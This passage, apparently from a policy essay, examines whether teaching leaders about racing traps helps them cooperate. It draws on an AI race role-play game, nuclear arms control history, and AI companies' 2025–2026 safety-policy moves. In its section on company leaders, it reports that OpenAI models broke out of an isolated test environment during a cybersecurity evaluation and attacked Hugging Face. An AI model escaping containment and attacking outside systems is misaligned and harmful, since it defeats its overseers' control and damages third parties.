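Some of the disagreement may arise because people face different questions. Someone judging a treaty already has a cooperative option, while someone deciding how to respond to a rival's weapons may not. Military advisers have also noticed this problem. In a monograph for American policymakers on competition with China, Abbe (2026) discusses the risks of relying on perspective-taking to correct misperceptions.

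### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teaches people about an AI race by having them take part in a simulated one. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, began designing it after a 2017 visit to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he took part in a three-person role-play that ended badly. CSER describes the current version as a training workshop for present and future decision makers. A session usually lasts about four hours and has four to twelve players, who act as elected officials and their advisers or as the heads of technology companies. Each round covers two years, and the story often runs into the 2030s.

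Successive cohorts of AI doctoral students have played the game, and so have people at leading AI laboratories. Few of the experiments discussed so far included people that close to the real decisions.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games. Their paper reports that races between teams were destabilising, and that international agreements emerged during play but were hard to make robust. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the project as supporting the fear that runaway competition will push developers into reckless choices.

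This is weak evidence about how real leaders would behave. The designers built the game to let people feel the tensions of a highly competitive environment, and at one stage they added victory conditions, so some of the racing comes from the design. Players also face no real consequences if they cause a disaster, and they may find reckless play more fun. On the other hand, they raced even though they had four hours to talk face to face, which greatly raised cooperation in the laboratory. Talk may do less when people represent teams and are trying to win a game, or when others can secretly break promises.

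It is also unclear what the players learned. CSER says the organisers survey participants before and after the game, but the effects Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe are the facilitators' impressions. Watching a simulated race end in catastrophe might make players more willing to give something up for an agreement, while watching a rival team break an agreement might teach them never to rely on one, a lesson that spread through some of Chaudhuri's chains of players.

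Avin responded to a bad ending by building a tool to warn others, but he was already studying these risks. A better test would randomly assign people to play now or later. Before the second group played, it would ask both groups what they expected rivals to do and have them play a stag hunt for money. Comparing games in which the agreement held with games in which it collapsed would also help.

### Do officials behave like the people in experiments?

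Most of the people in these experiments were students, online volunteers or ordinary citizens, while an AI race depends on a fairly small number of executives and officials. Researchers have often assumed that elites like these think differently from the public. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and the general public, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences. Elites and the public did hold different views on foreign policy, but many of these gaps came from the kinds of people who become elites rather than from their expertise.

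This makes it more plausible that officials would react to a message about a race roughly as other people do. However, people who react alike to a survey may still play a prisoner's dilemma differently, and findings about political elites may not apply to company executives. Real decisions also come with more background than a survey scenario. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found that adding detail to a scenario weakened the effects of experimental treatments, so a name or a short message may do less in a ministry than in a survey.

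More thinking might help leaders. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people's first instinct in a conflict is to stand firm and retaliate, while careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence comes from an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large collection of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War, and the case of Ronald Reagan. This evidence fits Dawes's prediction better than most of the experiments on quick and slow decisions, and it includes people who held real power. But officials who think more carefully may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and only the time-pressure experiment could rule this out.

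Officials can also be wrong about their own voters. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If they make the same mistake about AI, some may race partly because they think voters insist on winning, and polls like the one by Change Research could correct that belief. Andre and colleagues raised donations to a climate charity with this kind of correction.

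Finally, leaders seldom decide alone. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to the biases that make people hawkish. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the debate. A lesson on racing traps would probably have to reach several people around a leader to make much difference.

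The order in which those people learn things could matter too. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025), groups and individuals judged how determined an adversary was. Groups started with higher estimates and changed their minds less when new information arrived. A committee whose first briefing describes a rival as extremely determined may keep that view even after inspectors report that the rival has slowed down.

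## Nuclear arms control as a case of teaching governments about a race

Researchers rarely get to experiment on people in power, but American scientists and strategists did once try to teach two governments about the race they were in. From the early 1960s, they argued that building defences against nuclear missiles would make the other side build more missiles and leave nobody safer. They had to convince their own government first and then the Soviet one. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them only two defensive bases. Historians disagree about how much these arguments contributed to the treaty.

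### Why a defence could make both sides less safe

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out much of the theory in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. As Cameron explains in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), they worried that a country expecting a nuclear war would gain "an enormous advantage" by striking first, because it could destroy many enemy missiles on the ground. Each side therefore kept its forces ready to fire quickly. This created a stag hunt in which both sides might start a war that neither wanted, and that could kill millions, because each thought the other was about to attack. Schelling and Halperin wanted agreements that would reduce the advantage of going first by favouring weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, such as hidden or well-protected missiles, over weapons suited to a surprise attack.

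In this theory, defences can belong with the weapons suited to a surprise attack. A country that can shoot down 100 warheads gets little protection if its enemy fires 1,000. But if it first destroys all but 100 of the enemy's warheads in a surprise attack, it can shoot down the rest. The enemy may therefore see building the defence as preparation for a strike.

Defences could also speed up the arms race. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) said that 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy more than a third of its people and half of its industry, and that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case". If Soviet defences might stop half of the incoming warheads, the United States would need to launch 800 to be sure of delivering 400. If the defences then stopped only a quarter, 600 would arrive, and the Soviet Union would suffer more than if it had built no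 defences. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson in January 1967 that more people would die in a nuclear war if both countries built defences, because each side tends to overcompensate.

In the race table, a country that builds a defence alone hopes for 4 points. According to this lesson, it would keep them only until its rival had built more missiles, and then both would be back at 1 point with less money. Students in Santa Clara learned that a selfish player should defect, whereas this lesson gave even a selfish government a reason to hold back.

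### How the argument reached Moscow

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) is the main account of how the idea spread. Adler attributes the spread to an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy goal. The American government adopted this community's ideas as the basis for negotiation, Soviet experts and officials came to share them, and the 1972 treaty put them into practice. Adler stresses that the community was national in origin and consisted of several factions, which had common ground against rival thinkers and policies.

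The members of this community wrote for the public, advised presidents and met their Soviet counterparts. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and a revised edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies. Some members had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The Pugwash conferences brought them together with Soviet scientists who had contacts in their own government. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. From 1965 a smaller Soviet-American group on disarmament, known as the Doty group, met for ten years.

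The Americans may have expected too much of logical argument. Adler cites Johan Holst, who noticed that Western delegates to earlier East-West talks often thought they could convince the other side this way. In the early 1960s, researchers at RAND, an American institute that advised the Air Force, found that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in this kind of arms control. James Dougherty, writing in 1973, saw some change in Soviet attitudes after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he was right, the fear caused by the crisis may have influenced the Soviets as much as the seminars did.

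Soviet officers were also arguing among themselves. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) quotes General Talenskii, who concluded in 1965 that it was a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin replied that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". The Soviet Union had paraded what looked like an anti-missile weapon in November 1964 and was building a missile defence around Moscow.

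Nye's argument is broader than Adler's. He looks at five areas of the nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of each side's forces. Governments learned to different degrees in each area, and their learning and their agreements shaped each other. Nye separates simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities. The US Air Force showed simple learning when it watched the Soviets keep railway-mounted missiles in garrisons and decided that this might be safe enough. Explaining a race to a government might produce only simple learning, which may lead it to race more skilfully.

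### Lunch at Glassboro

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had come to accept the case against missile defence and wanted to persuade others, but his military chiefs were not convinced. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*, he told President Johnson that he and the chiefs disagreed on only five major issues, one of which was missile defence.

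Two months later Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, heard the argument from British ministers in London. According to a State Department (1967) official's notes from the British record, Kosygin said he "fully understood" that one side's defences stimulated the other to develop new offensive weapons, but he rejected the conclusion. He said any child knew that offensive weapons were cheaper, but it was a strange philosophy to care about "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He argued that nuclear war would be impossible if every country could perfect its defences, and that countries that gave up defences would spend the savings on missiles. He wanted a programme to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, and thought the British were simply supporting the Americans.

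In June 1967 Johnson met Kosygin at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, and asked McNamara to explain the problem over lunch. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official digest of the talks, records McNamara proposing limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied as if the Americans wanted to limit only defences. He complained that McNamara had taken a "commercial approach" in a recent speech, and that afternoon he said he was still shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

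Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that talks would be academic while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. At the same lunch, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Johnson how hard it was to refuse all the people who asked him for funds for peaceful projects. He understood how the race worked and had a budget to protect, but he still put off talks.

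One reason may be that he distrusted the teacher. The United States then had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, far more than the Soviet Union had. An agreement to stop might have looked like a way to keep that lead. American diplomats knew it might look that way. A letter sent from Moscow to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 4 August 1967, now in the National Security Archive, says that the United States was "not trying to freeze an advantage".

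According to the letter, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought Johnson should have had McNamara talk to Kosygin privately, because the large audience had inhibited McNamara. The lunch also broke up before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin had found his own private conversation with McNamara much more convincing. He also said that a diplomat in Moscow could hardly defend an agreement when its opponents, by whom he clearly meant the military, could produce all kinds of technical arguments. In Chaudhuri's experiment, advice worked best when everyone heard it together, but those players didn't have to impress generals or allies, and a leader who does may need to hear an argument in private before he can agree with it in public.

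### Warning against defences and building one

McNamara had finished the first draft of a speech announcing an American missile defence by 2 August, less than six weeks after Glassboro, according to a memorandum from Rostow to Johnson (Rostow, 1967). He gave the speech in San Francisco on 18 September, and most of what he said about missile defence was an argument against it. He described a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). If the United States built a heavy defence, he said, the Soviets would increase their offensive forces enough to cancel it out. He then announced a limited system, costing about $5 billion, to protect the country from China. He insisted that an agreement with the Soviet Union was as urgent as ever.

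McNamara acknowledged the danger. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, quotes his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it" into a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union. He was also under heavy pressure at home. According to a State Department history, he had told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full system, but that he still thought deployment was wrong.

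So the man who understood the trap best, and explained it to both governments, took a step into it himself. It is hard to call the speech a simple failure, though, because some people saw the system as a way to make the Soviets negotiate. Time's *The Missing Card* quotes a RAND expert who said the United States had been "missing a card". Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, opposed a heavy defence but hoped the light one would lead to talks. The Soviet government agreed to talks in 1968, after the announcement. That timing fits the view that pressure changed its mind, but by then it had also had another year to think about the argument.

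The lesson's authors were American, and their own government was already reacting to the Soviet defence around Moscow as the lesson predicted. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists measures such as speeding up the Poseidon submarine missile and fitting each Minuteman III with three warheads that could hit separate targets.

### Who wanted the treaty, and why

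President Richard Nixon took office in 1969 wanting some kind of missile defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a government divided over the issue. Gerard Smith, who led the arms control agency, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, wanted to ban missile defences, which they considered destabilising. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build, and they proposed a system with twelve sites.

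The Senate approved the first phase in August 1969, when the vice president broke a 50-50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, and began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. In April 1970 the American negotiators proposed one or two bases for each side, and the Soviets immediately accepted the principle. When the Pentagon later thought that Congress might fund more sites, it pressed for a four-to-one advantage in bases. The Soviets refused, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, settled on equal numbers in May 1972.

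The treaty also included terms that Laird's side wanted, allowing research and some testing and letting either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Laird's side saw the treaty as a pause until Congress was willing to pay for the technology, while the other side of the American government saw it as a permanent ban on something dangerous. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001.

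Maurer's account seriously challenges Adler's, since the officials whose change of mind opened the way to the treaty had not accepted the lesson. But they changed their minds because of Congress, which the experts had helped to turn against missile defence. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured the system, complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who usually spoke in public opposed it. One scholar whom Adler cites thought the scientists' testimony discredited the assumption that more arms always meant more security. The lesson may have worked mainly on senators, who controlled the money and had no missile programmes of their own to protect. Some of them probably opposed the system for other reasons, such as its cost, the Vietnam War or voters who didn't want nuclear interceptors near their homes.

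Cost and technical weakness may explain more than teaching does. Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race while he was paying for Vietnam and his social programmes, and Mansfield spoke of $40 billion for each country. Missiles carrying several warheads could overwhelm either side's defence, and the Americans closed their only completed base in 1976, so perhaps the two governments gave up a weapon that didn't work. But the defence was a bad purchase largely because the other side could add warheads more cheaply, which is what the experts were teaching. Kosygin had called this argument the commercial approach. Cost and technical weakness also don't explain why the two governments needed a treaty to avoid wasting money, unless each feared what would happen if it stopped alone. Johnson also feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone.

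The Soviet side is harder to judge because much less of the record is available. Adler lists several other Soviet motives, including the American lead in technology, the arrival of multiple warheads, the wish for equal status and the hope of spending more on civilians. A government that expected to lose a race in missile defence would have wanted to cancel it whether or not it accepted Schelling's arguments.

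### More warheads, and a new use for the word "stability"

If both governments had fully accepted the theory, they would have limited multiple warheads too, because these can make striking first worthwhile. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. If each missile carries three, the attacker can fire 667 missiles, aim two warheads at every silo and destroy about 750. The attacker then has 333 missiles left and the victim has about 250.

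The agreement on offensive weapons that accompanied the 1972 treaty capped the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Cameron points out that this made things worse by the standards of Schelling and Halperin, as Schelling recognised, because it limited the number of targets while the number of warheads grew. The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971, and the Soviets followed on land in 1974 and at sea in 1979. Smith and his allies had warned against these weapons with much the same arguments they used against defences, but the Americans were ahead and many officials wanted to keep the lead.

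Cameron also describes how officials who had ignored the idea of strategic stability began to use the term in the 1970s, mostly to describe the threat from large Soviet missiles. They said little about accurate American ones. President Ronald Reagan's administration went further and presented its own new missiles and missile defences as stabilising. Soviet negotiators in the 1980s defended something closer to the original theory, because mutual vulnerability now protected them. Cameron argues that the START I treaty of 1991 mainly reflected the American version and tilted the nuclear balance towards the United States.

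Teaching had given both governments a shared vocabulary, and each used it to ask for limits on the other's best weapons. Officials still did not treat the race as normal, since they felt they had to justify new missiles as good for stability. But being able to discuss a racing trap in these terms does not mean a government has learned to avoid it.

### Did the Soviet government accept the doctrine?

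Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, argued in 1977 that the Soviet leadership had never accepted mutual deterrence and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. Pipes relied heavily on Soviet military writings. Raymond Garthoff, a former American negotiator, replied in 1978 that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence as a fact and had negotiated on that basis. Both could find support in Soviet writings, as the exchange between Talenskii and Rybkin shows. Armies usually plan to win a war if it comes, so their plans are poor evidence of whether political leaders think the war can be won.

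The Soviet government's later conduct is a better test. It mostly kept to the ABM Treaty. The major exception was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation. In April 1972, a few weeks before the ABM Treaty, it had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling germ weapons. It then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who emigrated that year, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

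The difference probably came from how easily each side could see what the other was doing, and had little to do with how well Soviet leaders understood the two races. A missile defence needs big radars and launch sites, which take years to build and can be photographed by satellites. A laboratory growing anthrax looks much like one making vaccines, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Multiple warheads were in between. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, though each side could watch the other's test flights. Governments held back most where they could see each other. Similarly, students in Mollerstrom's experiment cooperated regardless of the game's name when one could see what the other had done.

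Officials who knew the logic of an arms race in detail did reach an agreement, so explaining a trap doesn't always destroy the chance of escaping it. We can't tell from this one case how large the effect of teaching was, because nobody can rerun the 1960s without Schelling, Pugwash or McNamara. The published record also overrepresents people who thought they had taught someone something.

The conditions were unusual as well. Only two countries had to agree, they could check on each other by satellite, and their experts had been meeting for more than a decade before the treaty. Each side also had enough weapons to survive some cheating by the other. An EA Forum post recommends Adler's article as a model of how experts can influence powerful institutions, and its author has drawn lessons from Adler's work for military AI. An AI agreement on this model would need a substitute for the satellites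 and a way to handle more than two competitors. A third country had already undermined the case for restraint between two countries in 1967, when McNamara justified the American missile defence by pointing to China.

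## How AI company leaders and governments have used the race argument

Like McNamara, many AI decision makers know how a racing trap works. Several have explained it in public, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Some make the race argument, that they must move fast or may relax their precautions because their rivals won't hold back. Others say the same rivalry is why everyone should slow down together. In 2026, Anthropic made both arguments within seven months.

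### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules that grow stricter as its models become more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

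The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change in its policy to "a collective action problem". It argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers, so one that paused alone might make things worse. In that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still lists measures it will take whatever others do, such as filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. It also lists stricter measures that it wants the whole industry to take, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

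Anthropic concedes in the same introduction that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise because of a prediction about its rivals, and that kind of prediction is the part of a lesson on racing traps most likely to turn a conditional cooperator into a defector. Its own experience offered some grounds for a more hopeful prediction. In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. It also introduced its stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than pausing, so this doesn't show that anyone would have joined Anthropic in a pause.

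The announcement also gave reasons other than competition. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require the next set of protections, which left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. The American government had turned its attention to competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest protections, since RAND had judged that the highest standard of security against theft of a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels of protection so loosely that it would always comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

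A public promise to pause is a commitment in Katzke and Futerman's sense, because a company that breaks it loses some of its reputation. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Rivals who reason this way might help bring about the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

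### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The new promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic would need evidence of | What it promises | Would it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| **It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one** | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
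| **All competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained** | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
| **One competitor has a much better protection that costs no more to adopt** | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

This resembles the table that Fischbacher and colleagues asked players in Zurich to fill in, and the second row is what a conditional cooperator would write. The condition is hard to meet, however. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and each is 80 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others. The chance that all four are careful is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the promise would probably not apply even though each competitor is fairly trustworthy. If all five companies adopted the same rule and waited for strong evidence about the others, none would have to go first. The consequences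 are milder than in the race table, since a company in doubt falls back on its own safety plan instead of abandoning its precautions. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, so the terms may have changed.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had adopted a clause about rivals ten months earlier. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause in particular.

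OpenAI's clause is closer to tit-for-tat than Anthropic's reasoning is, because it responds to what a rival has done rather than to a prediction. Its weak point is the check on overall risk, because a second dangerous system adds less danger than the first. Suppose the first release makes some disaster 5 percent likely and each later one adds half a percentage point. Each of four later developers could honestly conclude that its own release made little difference, but together they would raise the risk to 7 percent.

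OpenAI may have since removed the clause. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because one of its models had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### The American government's race

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan compares this contest to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power. It recommends cutting regulation, building data centres faster, exporting American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. It also recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, and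 tests of the most capable models for risks to national security.

The plan covers the gain from winning and the prediction that the rival is trying to win, which are two of the four things a lesson on a racing trap can contain. It includes little about what both countries would lose if both rushed, or how both could hold back. Without the shared loss there is no trap, and the contest looks more like the one between Adam Smith's butcher and baker. Hurrying is the sensible choice for anyone who sees it that way. The space race is an apt comparison on this view, because the Soviet Union suffered little harm from losing the race to the Moon.

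In September 2026 the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Around the same time, Trump rejected proposals to cooperate with China on safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The White House did agree to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

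### Company leaders ask everyone to slow down

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei had called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He warned that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks of AI worse, and gave two reasons for acting now. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and progress had been much faster since the summer. Second, in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage.

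He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

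In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The order of the steps suits a stag hunt, because developers who can see each other's conduct have less reason to fear being the only careful one. But the same plan also includes the race argument. Amodei wants to slow down without losing commercial advantage or the American lead, so companies in democracies could delay only as much as their lead over China allows. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. McNamara similarly urged restraint towards one rival while citing another as a reason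 to build.

In the follow-up essay, Amodei also describes a way to use competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

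Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs the rival company SpaceXAI, also responded favourably. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman supports independent auditors and shared standards but insists that slowing down doesn't mean stopping. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

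Critics noted that the company making the race argument could benefit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader in a race gains from any agreement that preserves everyone's position, as Kosygin probably suspected when Johnson proposed talks at Glassboro. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, compares AI safety rules to drug approval rules so costly that they would keep cheap generic medicines off the market.

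### When coordination looks like a cartel

Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow waiver from American antitrust law to hold some conversations about safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two days after Amodei wrote this, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

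On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs cite the whole sequence of events as evidence of an illegal agreement. In their view, Amodei's request shows that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait shows that they went ahead anyway. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no internal documents. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm is that paying subscribers would get improved products more slowly.

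The case is difficult because a cartel and an escape from a racing trap have the same structure. Two shops that both charge high prices each earn 3, but either can earn 4 by undercutting the other, and if both cut prices each earns 1, as in the race table. Competition law deliberately keeps the shops in this prisoner's dilemma because customers gain when the shops cut prices. An agreement between AI developers would benefit the public if careless development mainly harms outsiders, but a court would first have to accept that it does.

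American courts have been reluctant to accept such claims. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is unreasonable. That case concerned bidding, though, and a court might accept shared safety tests more readily than an agreed limit on progress.

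Companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad waiver but have found little support in government. According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration sees the request as an attempt by big companies to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Constantin notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver.

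Altman may be right that much of the work can begin without one. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already lets the companies work together on safety in several ways, some with more legal protection than others. Still, the lawsuit could make executives more careful about what they say to each other. In laboratory experiments, letting people discuss a dilemma raised cooperation more than almost anything else researchers have tried, but the plaintiffs are using a public discussion of the dilemma as evidence against the people who took part. No court has yet ruled on whether they are allowed to do this.

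### Showing rivals how far you have got

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a form of restraint that each company could adopt on its own. Companies would adopt the same limits on pretraining loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until they understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss over time.

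In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve, which he called "responding in kind". Anthropic could see what the other company had done before replying, and names and expectations mattered least in Mollerstrom's experiment when players moved in this order. Kaplan also warned that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a developer could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

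Publishing such curves shows who is ahead, which can make rivals rush in the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues and of Ding. Anthropic seems to worry about this too. In November, METR, an outside evaluator, reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators inside a company can therefore verify its conduct without being able to convince its rivals. Anthropic does publish some figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and expects them to shift if companies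 coordinate.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of their proposal, they argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas under shared rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. They left the exact thresholds open. They see the race as dangerous but want to keep its benefits, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

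### Restraint without an agreement

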